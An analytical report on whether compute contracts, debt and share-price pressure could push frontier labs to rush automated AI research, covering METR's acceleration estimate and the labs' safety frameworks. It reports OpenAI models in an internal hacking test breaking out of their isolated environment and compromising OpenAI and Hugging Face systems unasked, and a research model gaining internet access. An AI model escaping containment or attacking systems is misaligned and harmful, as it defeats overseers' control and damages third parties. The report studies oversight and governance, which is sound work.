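A lab might hesitate less over a safety pause if its contracts let it suspend payments until the pause ended. Neither Zinner's account of the contracts nor Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) mentions such a term. Anthropic can leave its three big cloud contracts early only because of something the supplier has done or failed to do, so its own decision to pause would not qualify. A private arrangement could still exist, because Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it filed.

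If the government barred Anthropic from training a model, the company could still legally pay rent for computing power, so it could still owe its minimum payments unless its contracts excused them.

How much this matters depends on what the lab pauses. Anthropic must pay its suppliers the minimums whether or not it uses the compute for research. If it stopped using a model for research, it could use the freed compute to serve customers and keep its income. Withdrawing a model from sale would be far more expensive, because revenue would fall while the bills stayed the same. The contracts therefore put more pressure on decisions about public releases than on those about internal deployment, where automated research happens.

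An agreement with Broadcom comes closest to a payment holiday. Anthropic can pay up to $42 billion of rent on chips by issuing notes to Broadcom instead of paying cash. The notes carry 9 percent interest, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period" under the contract, and the interest is added to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic paid $5 billion of rent this way, it would owe about $7.8 billion after five years at the lower rate and $9.5 billion at the higher one. Though expensive, this would let a lab short of cash keep its chips through a pause.

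Suppliers could offer a true suspension clause cheaply while compute is scarce, because they could find other uses for the chips if a lab stopped paying for six months and returned them. SpaceX told American regulators in June that it could easily find other customers for Anthropic's capacity, or use it for its own models. In a glut, the clause would cost suppliers much more, and labs would have more reason to want it.

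### Whether lenders will limit the build-out

Commitments on this scale depend on loans to build the capacity. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of leading labs' compute. The article studies an expansion that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Outside investors had since provided nearly $50 billion of debt for it, much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

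About $34.5 billion of this debt pays for TPU chips through the special-purpose vehicle that Apollo and Blackstone set up, and Anthropic leases the chips for five years. Two senior groups of lenders provide $30 billion with Broadcom's support, most of it at 5.75 percent interest. A junior group lends the other $4.5 billion at 8.5 percent without that support, and is repaid only after the senior groups.

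If Anthropic stopped paying when all $34.5 billion of the debt was outstanding, and the chips then sold for $17 billion, the senior lenders would take all $17 billion, Broadcom would pay them the missing $13 billion, and the junior lenders would lose everything. Broadcom's exposure is reportedly capped at $29 billion. The full debt will probably never be outstanding at once, because the vehicle borrows in about 16 stages and repays as the rent comes in.

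The other $15.2 billion pays for five data centres. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents the buildings from their developers and supplies the space to Anthropic. Google promises to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying, and at one site, Lake Mariner, it can pay the missed rent and take over the lease. If Anthropic's failure caused Fluidstack to fail too, Google, which owns the rival lab Google DeepMind, could end up with the space. A lab that defaults may therefore strengthen a rival, which gives its leaders a reason to fear default even if they don't care about their shareholders' money.

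In Anthropic's case, events since August mostly support Epoch AI's conclusion. Two days before its shares began trading, Anthropic expected to sell them for $70 to $78 each. Investors paid $83 and bought more shares than it had first offered, in a month when shares in other AI companies fell sharply. Anthropic also had $14.8 billion in undrawn credit.

Anthropic's suppliers look less secure. In its November amendment, Anthropic added a warning that some of them depend on outside finance or credit support, and that its capacity could arrive late, cost more or never arrive if that support ended. Nscale, another supplier, has promised only its "best efforts" to find financing. CoreWeave's borrowing costs rose this autumn, which suggests that the risk is real. Epoch AI's own example also supports the warning, since lenders supplied 87 percent of the chip debt only with Broadcom's backing. Epoch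 AI's argument holds best for labs whose suppliers have strong credit and want to sell more chips.

A credit squeeze among suppliers would also reduce the financial pressure on a lab. If Nscale or Lambda could not build what it had promised, Anthropic would have less compute but probably also smaller bills. The take-or-pay contracts hurt a lab most when suppliers deliver everything on time and its customers stop buying.

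### What Anthropic told investors about automated research

Anthropic's warnings to investors run to about 69,800 words, more than four times as many as Meta published before its own listing, by the count in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of, because investors cannot easily sue over a danger they were warned about. The length of the list is therefore poor evidence of how seriously Anthropic takes any risk on it.

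Mowshowitz, who read the whole filing, thinks it underplays the danger. In his view, Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and treats controlling AI systems as a mostly routine problem because it wants to look as much like a normal company as possible. He also thinks Anthropic understates how much it would pay for safety. If he is right about that, investors may be surprised when the company does accept a large cost, and may oppose it more strongly.

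Mowshowitz's name for Anthropic's core business plan, "closing the loop", is the company's own phrase. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic uses it for a future stage, dated only "20XX?", in which AI agents could build and train models themselves. Anthropic also warns there that full recursive self-improvement might make people more likely to lose control of AI systems. The company thus expects such a stage to be possible and regards it as dangerous, but the claim that its business depends on reaching it is Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus.

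Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down alone. He says the company is willing to let outside evaluators work inside it, but wants any broader slowing of AI progress to apply to the whole industry. That position fits pressure from competition better than pressure from debt, and so does the fear of losing to rivals that he sees behind "closing the loop".

Anthropic says it will pay for its compute through sales. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," it told investors in a passage that Kahn quotes. This is weak support for the fourth link in the chain, the idea that a lab's leaders see automated research as their way to pay the bills. But a company could have both plans, and better models would bring in more customers.

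### Who can press Anthropic

The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses a majority of Anthropic's directors and can remove them. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes for the remaining seats, so public investors could not elect a director the founders opposed, even if they bought every ordinary share.

According to Mowshowitz, the founders and staff can still overrule the Trust if they act together. Employees have special shares with votes only on certain matters, and they lose the shares if they join a competitor. These shares earn no money, but founders and employees of a company like this usually own ordinary shares too. The people who can overrule the Trust may therefore gain or lose a lot of money as the share price changes.

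The share price is the most plausible source of financial pressure on Anthropic, and this pressure does not depend on debt. The company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. If news of a six-month pause lowered the share price by 10 percent, shareholders would lose $175 billion on paper, five times the commitments that would fall due in those six months. As in Stein's model, such a fall matters most when managers or the company are about to sell shares. Existing shareholders sold only about $2 billion of shares in the public offering, and Anthropic has just raised enough money to wait before selling more shares. The pressure will grow as employees sell their shares or the company needs more money.

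The law leaves Anthropic's directors a good deal of freedom. Because the company is a Delaware public benefit corporation, they must balance several interests, including those of people materially affected by its conduct. A director who delays a profitable model can cite that duty. But Delaware law does not specify how much weight each interest deserves, and it generally protects directors who make an informed decision without a personal conflict of interest.

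Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and in a listed company they must hold at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. People whom an AI system might harm cannot sue to enforce it, so the law does little to discourage a lab from rushing, though it does make caution easier to defend.

Ordinary shareholders can still sell, refuse to buy new shares, or sue over misleading statements. Lenders have even less influence for now. Other companies owe most of the debt that finances Anthropic's compute, and their lenders rely on the rent, the chips and the guarantors for repayment. A lender can refuse the next loan, but a lab with almost $250 billion doesn't need to borrow soon.

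Suppliers have more influence because they control both compute and some of Anthropic's future funding. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more on request until the end of 2030, depending on Anthropic's revenue and on conditions in certain compute agreements. Google can delay part of the money if Anthropic misses the revenue targets, although Anthropic says it has exceeded them so far. Amazon has offered up to $15 billion in $5 billion installments, each available when Anthropic reaches a compute capacity milestone.

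These are the clearest published terms under which outsiders reward Anthropic for growing fast. They reward sales and the use of more compute, so they could discourage Anthropic from withdrawing a product or slowing its expansion, but they give it no direct reason to let AI systems take over its research. The $35 billion on offer is less than a sixth of the cash Anthropic already has, and neither Amazon nor Google can use votes to force a decision. The agreements cap Amazon's stake at 12 percent and Google's at 14.99 percent unless the investor waives the limit, and Anthropic's strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares.

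### How OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind compare

Other leading labs face different kinds of pressure, partly because they would pay for a shortfall in different ways.

| Lab | Main source of money in a shortfall | Who controls the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own cash | The Trust and the founders |
| OpenAI | Investors and suppliers | A non-profit foundation that appoints the board |
| SpaceX's AI division | SpaceX's other businesses and rent from rival labs | Elon Musk |
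| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's profits, chiefly from advertising | Alphabet |

In 2025, OpenAI was in a much weaker financial position than Anthropic is now. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, gives figures from OpenAI's audited accounts for that year, which reached the press without an official filing. OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion and costs of $34 billion, an operating loss of $1.60 for every dollar it took in. About half of its costs were payments to Microsoft, which also owns part of the company. OpenAI's commitments were also larger than Anthropic's. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put them at about $1.4 trillion over the following eight years, but did not say how much OpenAI could cancel.

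These figures are a year old, and a lab's finances can change quickly. According to Zinner, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute in the first half of 2025 and 55 percent of its revenue a year later. OpenAI's revenue was already running at more than $25 billion a year by February 2026. But if its losses have stayed large, OpenAI depends more than Anthropic on investors' willingness to keep funding it, and its leaders have more reason to show investors rapid progress.

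OpenAI's formal protections resemble Anthropic's. It has also been a public benefit corporation since it reorganised in October 2025, and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints its directors and can remove them. After the reorganisation, the Foundation owned about 26 percent of the company and Microsoft about 27 percent. Unlike Anthropic's Trust, the Foundation therefore has a large financial stake in the company it oversees, although its mission is charitable.

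SpaceX has so far earned money by renting out compute that its own AI division might have used. Parekh (2026) reports in *Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX's AI Profit* that the AI business brought SpaceX its first profit as a public company in the third quarter of 2026. One customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, supplied about $5.0 billion of SpaceX's $14.6 billion of revenue that quarter. If Anthropic gives notice in 2027 and rents keep falling, SpaceX could have many idle chips and an AI lab that can use them. This is the spare-compute case, in which research becomes cheap even though no creditor is pressing for it. Musk was due to keep 85.1 percent of SpaceX's votes after its listing, so other shareholders could do little to stop him from going ahead with the research or pausing it.

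Alphabet pays Google DeepMind's bills, but DeepMind has to compete for chips with Search and with Alphabet's cloud customers, including Anthropic. Alphabet also owns part of Anthropic and guarantees some of the rent on Anthropic's data centres, so it would gain if Anthropic succeeded and lose if it failed. This makes the rivalry between DeepMind and Anthropic somewhat weaker for Alphabet, though perhaps not for DeepMind's researchers.

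DeepMind is therefore the lab least likely to rush because of debt. But Alphabet is an ordinary corporation. No trust or foundation chooses its directors, and it has no legal duty to balance profit against a public benefit. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of the votes. If they or Alphabet's managers wanted DeepMind to move faster, no outside body could overrule them on behalf of the public.

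## How far labs have automated their own research, and why

Lab leaders would gamble on automated research only if they thought it might work. By autumn 2026 they had good reason to think so, although outsiders can see little of the evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes that evidence as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". The most detailed releases come from Anthropic.

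### What the labs' own figures count

Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's shared codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Code per engineer has risen eightfold, but Anthropic acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

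A July note from METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, suggests why. AI code may be more than twice as long as human code that does the same job. Engineers also use AI to write code they would not have written otherwise, which may be worth only 5 to 20 percent as much as ordinary code. Suppose an engineer goes from 100 lines a day to 800, and 600 of those lines are worth a tenth as much as the rest. The engineer then writes eight times as much code, but its total value is only 2.6 times what it was before.

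Anthropic also polled 130 research staff in March. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with a model called Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks exactly what the question was and how long people spent answering it.

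In September Anthropic tried counting research tasks instead, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude counts as leading a task when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. It led about 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, and did none of the work fully autonomously.

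Having Claude grade its own contribution is an obvious weakness. The share of tasks Claude does also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If Claude instantly did the work that used to take 26 percent of the time, and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

OpenAI's milestone for September 2026 was an "automated research intern", a step towards the automated AI researcher that its chief executive, Sam Altman, expects by 2028. An intern usually carries out work that somebody else has chosen and will check, so the job title implies that the system can run experiments. It doesn't measure how much of OpenAI's research the system does or how much faster that research has become.

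| Measure at Anthropic | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Code written by Claude, May 2026 | Over 80% | Lines added to the shared codebase |
| Code per engineer, spring 2026 | 8 times the 2024 level | Lines, whatever their value |
| Staff survey, March 2026 | 4 times | Employees' guesses about their own output |
| Work led by Claude, August 2026 | 26% | Research and development work, as graded by Claude |
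| METR's assessment, October 2026 | About 2 times | Pace of improvement on well-specified tasks |

### METR's outside check

Only the last figure in the table comes from outside the company and measures how fast the models themselves are improving. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, reports that the data covered benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

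METR relied partly on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, and compared how quickly Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. It included unreleased models, dating each from when most employees could use it. Scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score. Other assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look larger than it was.

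Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This judgement concerns tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers, and nobody knows how well it applies to open-ended work.

METR was less certain about the cause. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's estimates imply AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast.

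Readers cannot check much of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR was free to share its main conclusions, but the public has to trust that the redacted evidence supports them.

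### How much of the acceleration came from extra compute

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so they would have to work far more than twice as fast to double the pace of progress. Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of its training compute and the software improvements that get more out of each chip. If training compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding those improvements takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of software progress follows the square root of their product:

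software progress ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

With experiment compute unchanged, a two- to threefold gain therefore requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times, though METR regarded the polls as very loose evidence.

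Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts that experiment compute stayed the same. If AI lets researchers test far more ideas, Anthropic has a strong reason to give them more chips. He assumes that software progress is proportional to labour to the power of 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power of 0.45. If AI quadruples effective labour and the lab also quadruples research compute, progress quadruples, and 45 percent of the gain is due to compute. The 80 percent that METR attributed to AI would then split into 44 percent for AI and 36 percent for compute.

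Tadepalli assumes that Anthropic expanded research compute as fast as AI expanded its labour. That would have been expensive during a shortage, so he may overestimate compute's contribution. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, which might have helped settle the question, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through.

### Whether automated research could use idle chips

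If Tadepalli's formula is roughly right, one more chip adds about 3.5 times as much to software progress as before when automation gives a lab ten times the labour. A lab that had automated much of its research would therefore have more use for idle compute than one that had not.

Anthropic's staff describe a similar change. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. Another said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written digest of Tadepalli's post. Anthropic reports far more new ideas and projects than it can pursue, though good ideas may still be scarce.

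Claude's ability to choose between ideas is harder to judge. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session turned out, acted as judge and preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64 percent of the time. But when Anthropic repeated the test with moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. A lab that ran every idea its models proposed could waste a lot of compute, though this would matter less if the chips would otherwise be idle.

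Small experiments are cheap. In April, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents study whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open safety problem. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Small clusters, whose rents fell most clearly in November, would suit research like this, but they would be much less useful for testing whether a finding holds at full scale. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says much algorithmic progress may depend on such tests.

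Researchers disagree about how far AI could speed up research without extra chips. Tom's Hardware contrasts Davidson's view that a lack of compute might not slow this process until its late stages with Epoch AI's argument that it would stall if neither labour nor compute is much use without the other. Epoch AI's view is reassuring when compute is scarce, but would be less so in a glut, because the compute that automated research needs would have become cheap.

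Labs could also run automated research on chips they don't use now, which could absorb a lot of stranded compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading labs together probably used less than half. Suppose they use 40 percent, half of it for research, and a slump leaves another 10 percent of the world's compute idle. If the labs used all the idle compute for research, their research compute would rise by half. Tadepalli's formula implies that, with the same labour, software progress would then speed up by only about 20 percent.

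A lab with idle chips could double its experiments much more easily than it could double the number of people checking them. Code review by people has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. IT之家 reports that the company's monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of AI agents' work each week for further checks, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer.

### The reasons labs give

Anthropic's most explicit reason for continuing is competition. It thinks slowing down would probably be good if that gave society more time to prepare, but argues that a lab pausing alone would mainly change who was in front. It expects to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably do the same. In *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*, Booth (2026) also describes Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to automate AI research. Perrigo (2026) notes in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive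 Race* that both companies also warn that self-improving AI is dangerous.

Anthropic also expects scientific benefits, because AI systems that can do AI research should be able to help in other sciences. It hopes they might solve safety problems that people have not. However, safety work uses a small share of its research compute. Anthropic estimated that share at 6 percent for one week in July, when AI-driven research and development used about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic says safety research usually needs less compute than training leading models, so these shares understate its safety effort.

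Lower costs are closer to a financial motive. Anthropic writes that doing the work "now costs almost nothing in human time", although it still takes compute, and predicts that companies of 100 people could do the work of much larger ones. But it doesn't mention its own compute contracts or investors as a reason to automate. It comes closest when it says that a sudden shortage of compute or electricity would make further investment by labs more expensive. It has told investors that it must expand revenue rapidly, but it didn't present automated research as the way to do so. Outsiders such as Cahn argue that only a transformative technology can repay what the industry has spent.

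The timing of automation is better evidence of its cause than company statements, because a company might not admit to pressure from its bills. Anthropic's compute bill fell steeply relative to its revenue between early 2025 and early 2026. Over roughly the same period, Claude went from writing almost none of the company's code to writing most of it. If compute bills were the main cause, automation should have advanced most when the bills were hardest to pay. Code per engineer rose sharply twice, first when Claude began to run code itself and again when it began to work alone for longer, which suggests that labs automate when their models become good enough. Both increases came during a shortage of compute, so Anthropic's record so far cannot show what a lab would do with idle chips and falling revenue.

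### Whether the figures are marketing

Anthropic published its essay in June and its 26 percent figure in September, then completed its share sale in November. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reported in September that leading labs thought self-improving AI was near. A company about to sell shares gains if investors believe that, so it has a reason to exaggerate, much as Global Crossing did when it reported its Cash Revenue.

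But in August Anthropic had given the public a lower figure than its private analysis supported. Its public report acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but said it was less than a doubling. Brinsa reports that the private version put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Investors gave Anthropic a reason to choose a high number, but it may also have had a reason to choose a low one, since, as Cotra points out, a doubling caused by AI is a capability threshold in its safety framework.

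METR was fairly independent. It took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. Even so, METR (2026) had published a review in May concluding that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence.

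Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's staff had not expected to find a large acceleration either, and that Ryan Greenblatt, whose model Tadepalli uses, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. People who change their minds after seeing private data are more persuasive than people who already agreed with the company, so Anthropic probably did not invent the acceleration to sell shares. It could still have influenced how large the acceleration looks, because it could refuse data requests and decided what METR could publish. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, so it is not evidence for OpenAI's description of its system as a research intern.

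The redactions are better explained by competition with other labs than by a wish to impress investors. A company trying only to impress investors would want METR to publish its strongest evidence. Anthropic withheld it, saying the details could accelerate other AI developers. Keeping trade secrets also benefits shareholders, but only because rivals could otherwise copy them.

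## What safety frameworks require and how labs have acted under pressure

If AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research, the company's safety framework should soon apply to that work. A framework can restrain a lab in a hurry only if it requires the lab to stop at some point, covers models used only inside the company, and leaves the decision about whether to proceed to someone who doesn't gain from going ahead. No framework at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind meets all three conditions.

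### The rules for AI that does AI research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets a capability threshold for automated research. The company reaches it if either its models become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or AI progress doubles in speed, with automation a plausible major cause and further acceleration likely. Doubling the speed means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year triples both compute and efficiency, a ninefold gain, so a year at double speed brings an 81-fold gain.

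METR's estimate of a doubling puts Anthropic close to this line. But the estimate is uncertain, and the company has to compare its current pace with the fastest it has sustained without much help from AI, so it could defend saying either that it has reached the line or that it hasn't. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make that decision.

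Crossing the threshold would not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop. For the whole industry, Anthropic recommends that a developer at this level make a strong case that nobody, including foreign governments and the developer's own chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models have not acquired dangerous goals. Anthropic's separate plans for itself are to log all critical AI development work and have AI check the logs, test its models' behaviour, fund ambitious security research, and publish the results with outside review. It says it cannot guarantee safety at that level by acting alone.

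OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is stricter on paper. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and it also requires safeguards during development at a "Critical" threshold. In the April 2025 version, AI reaches the High level for self-improvement when it is as useful as a strong mid-career engineer assisting each OpenAI researcher. It reaches the Critical level when it can fully automate AI research. One sign of this would be a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. OpenAI would then have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A lab that had doubled its pace could therefore be at Anthropic's threshold and still be far from OpenAI's Critical level.

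Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework has one threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI progress and another for AI that could do the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at a similar cost. It calls for stronger protection against theft of models that reach either threshold. Google also extended the safety reviews it had carried out before public releases to cover large-scale internal use of models with advanced research abilities.

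| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the threshold requires | Monitoring, testing and published risk reports | Tighter security at High, a halt at Critical | Tighter security and a safety review |
| Internal use | Covered mainly by reporting | Covered at the Critical level | Covered if large in scale |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, on advice from an internal group | Google's internal councils |
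| If rivals go ahead | No promise to pause alone | May relax its requirements, but must say so publicly | May not adopt measures that other labs don't |

Anthropic's rules on internal deployment are mostly about disclosure. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses much greater risks than those it has already described. If it put a model to work on autonomous research on 1 March and reached that decision on 15 March, it would have until 14 April to publish, so the model could spend six weeks working on its successor before the public heard of it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet new laws in America and Europe, covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight.

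Company insiders make the final decision at all three labs. At Anthropic, the two executives usually decide and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the Trust must approve the risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on what other developers are doing. At OpenAI, a board committee oversees decisions that the leadership has made.

None of the three labs allows itself to relax its rules because it is short of money. But each makes allowances for rivals, and a lab under financial pressure could use those allowances without citing its finances. Anthropic concedes that its safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Its Responsible Scaling Officer must also check major contracts against the policy. Anthropic's example is deployment partnerships, but the same check would be useful for a take-or-pay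 contract that makes a pause expensive.

### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone

Anthropic's rules used to be firmer. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the company promised in 2023 to pause development and deployment if it could not put the right safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. The 2024 and 2025 versions kept that commitment and added thresholds for AI research, including the ability to fully automate entry-level work.

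On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing it would have required Anthropic to set out the main risks from a model with goals of its own and explain how it had dealt with them. Two weeks later, the company replaced the whole policy and withdrew the promise to pause unilaterally.

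Jared Kaplan justified the change by saying that stopping would help nobody while competitors pressed ahead. Anthropic argues more fully in the new policy that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, notes that the change leaves the company much less constrained by its own rules.

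Two explanations fit the timing of the change better than a shortage of money does. Anthropic may have found that it could not measure its own threshold, or it may have become less willing to accept the rule as the rule came closer to applying. Rivalry and the hope of a high share price would both add to that unwillingness. A shortage of money is a poor explanation because Anthropic's compute bill was falling steeply relative to its revenue at the time, and it had no trouble attracting investors.

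Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will hold back until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such a case, it will match their precautions before proceeding. Neither promise covers a close race against a rival whose safety work is weak or unknown, which is the most dangerous case in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in such a race.

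Anthropic has also revised its definition of the threshold twice since February. The February text spoke of AI compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers took to include a doubling of researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic ruled out that reading and said it counts only a doubling in the pace of AI progress, which requires a much larger gain in productivity. In July it added that the threshold would not apply if AI made research far faster than it would otherwise be, but something else slowed it enough that overall progress stayed constant. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that this has "proven difficult to operationalize". That explanation is reasonable, but both changes made the threshold harder to reach while Anthropic was approaching it.

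In June Anthropic set out what a joint pause would require. Several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped. The agreement would need to specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic thinks verification would be harder than in arms control, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and a lab that cheated could take the lead.

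Anthropic published these conditions about a week after filing confidentially for its share sale, at a valuation of $965 billion. Nolan reports that some observers suspected hype. A company gives up very little by offering to pause under conditions that may never be met. But a company that thought only of its share price would be unlikely to choose that moment to tell investors it might stop work.

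### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI has paused and Anthropic has not, although OpenAI depends more on outside money. Little in OpenAI's earlier record suggested that it would pause. When it revised its framework in April 2025, it removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks. Fortune (2025) quoted a critic who was glad to see the document updated but accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments".

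The first pause followed an accident described in OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI's models, running with reduced safeguards in an internal test of their hacking skills, broke out of their isolated environment and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. Separately, on 7 August OpenAI concluded that its upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks.

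OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, sets out what the company had stopped:

- Straight after the accident, it halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet.
- For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it meant to release.
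- It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, without giving a date for restarting it.
- It kept many other experiments with Astra on hold until they met new security standards.

OpenAI continued smaller training runs and tests, and soon restored a limited, more secure way of running code. Some work on Astra already met the new standards, and safety research had priority in moving to the new systems. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also shifted resources towards safety.

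OpenAI admitted that it had not been monitoring every run in which models used tools. Its new rules require it to monitor all reinforcement learning and testing with tools on its stronger models. Fortune (2026) reports that when the monitoring system raises a serious alert, staff must pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The accident supports part of the claim about haste, because OpenAI had used powerful models before its safeguards were ready. OpenAI does not say why the safeguards were late, and nothing in its account suggests that money was the reason.

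The pause barely delayed OpenAI's products. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level, the first to do so, and within days the company released it with extra safeguards. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that by 11 September Sam Altman was discussing at a staff meeting a voluntary pause with rival labs. Several employees had resigned by then, and former researchers were warning the public.

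The second pause came before any such agreement. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI did not pause sales. During the pause, its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring labs to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper described a full safety case, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration.

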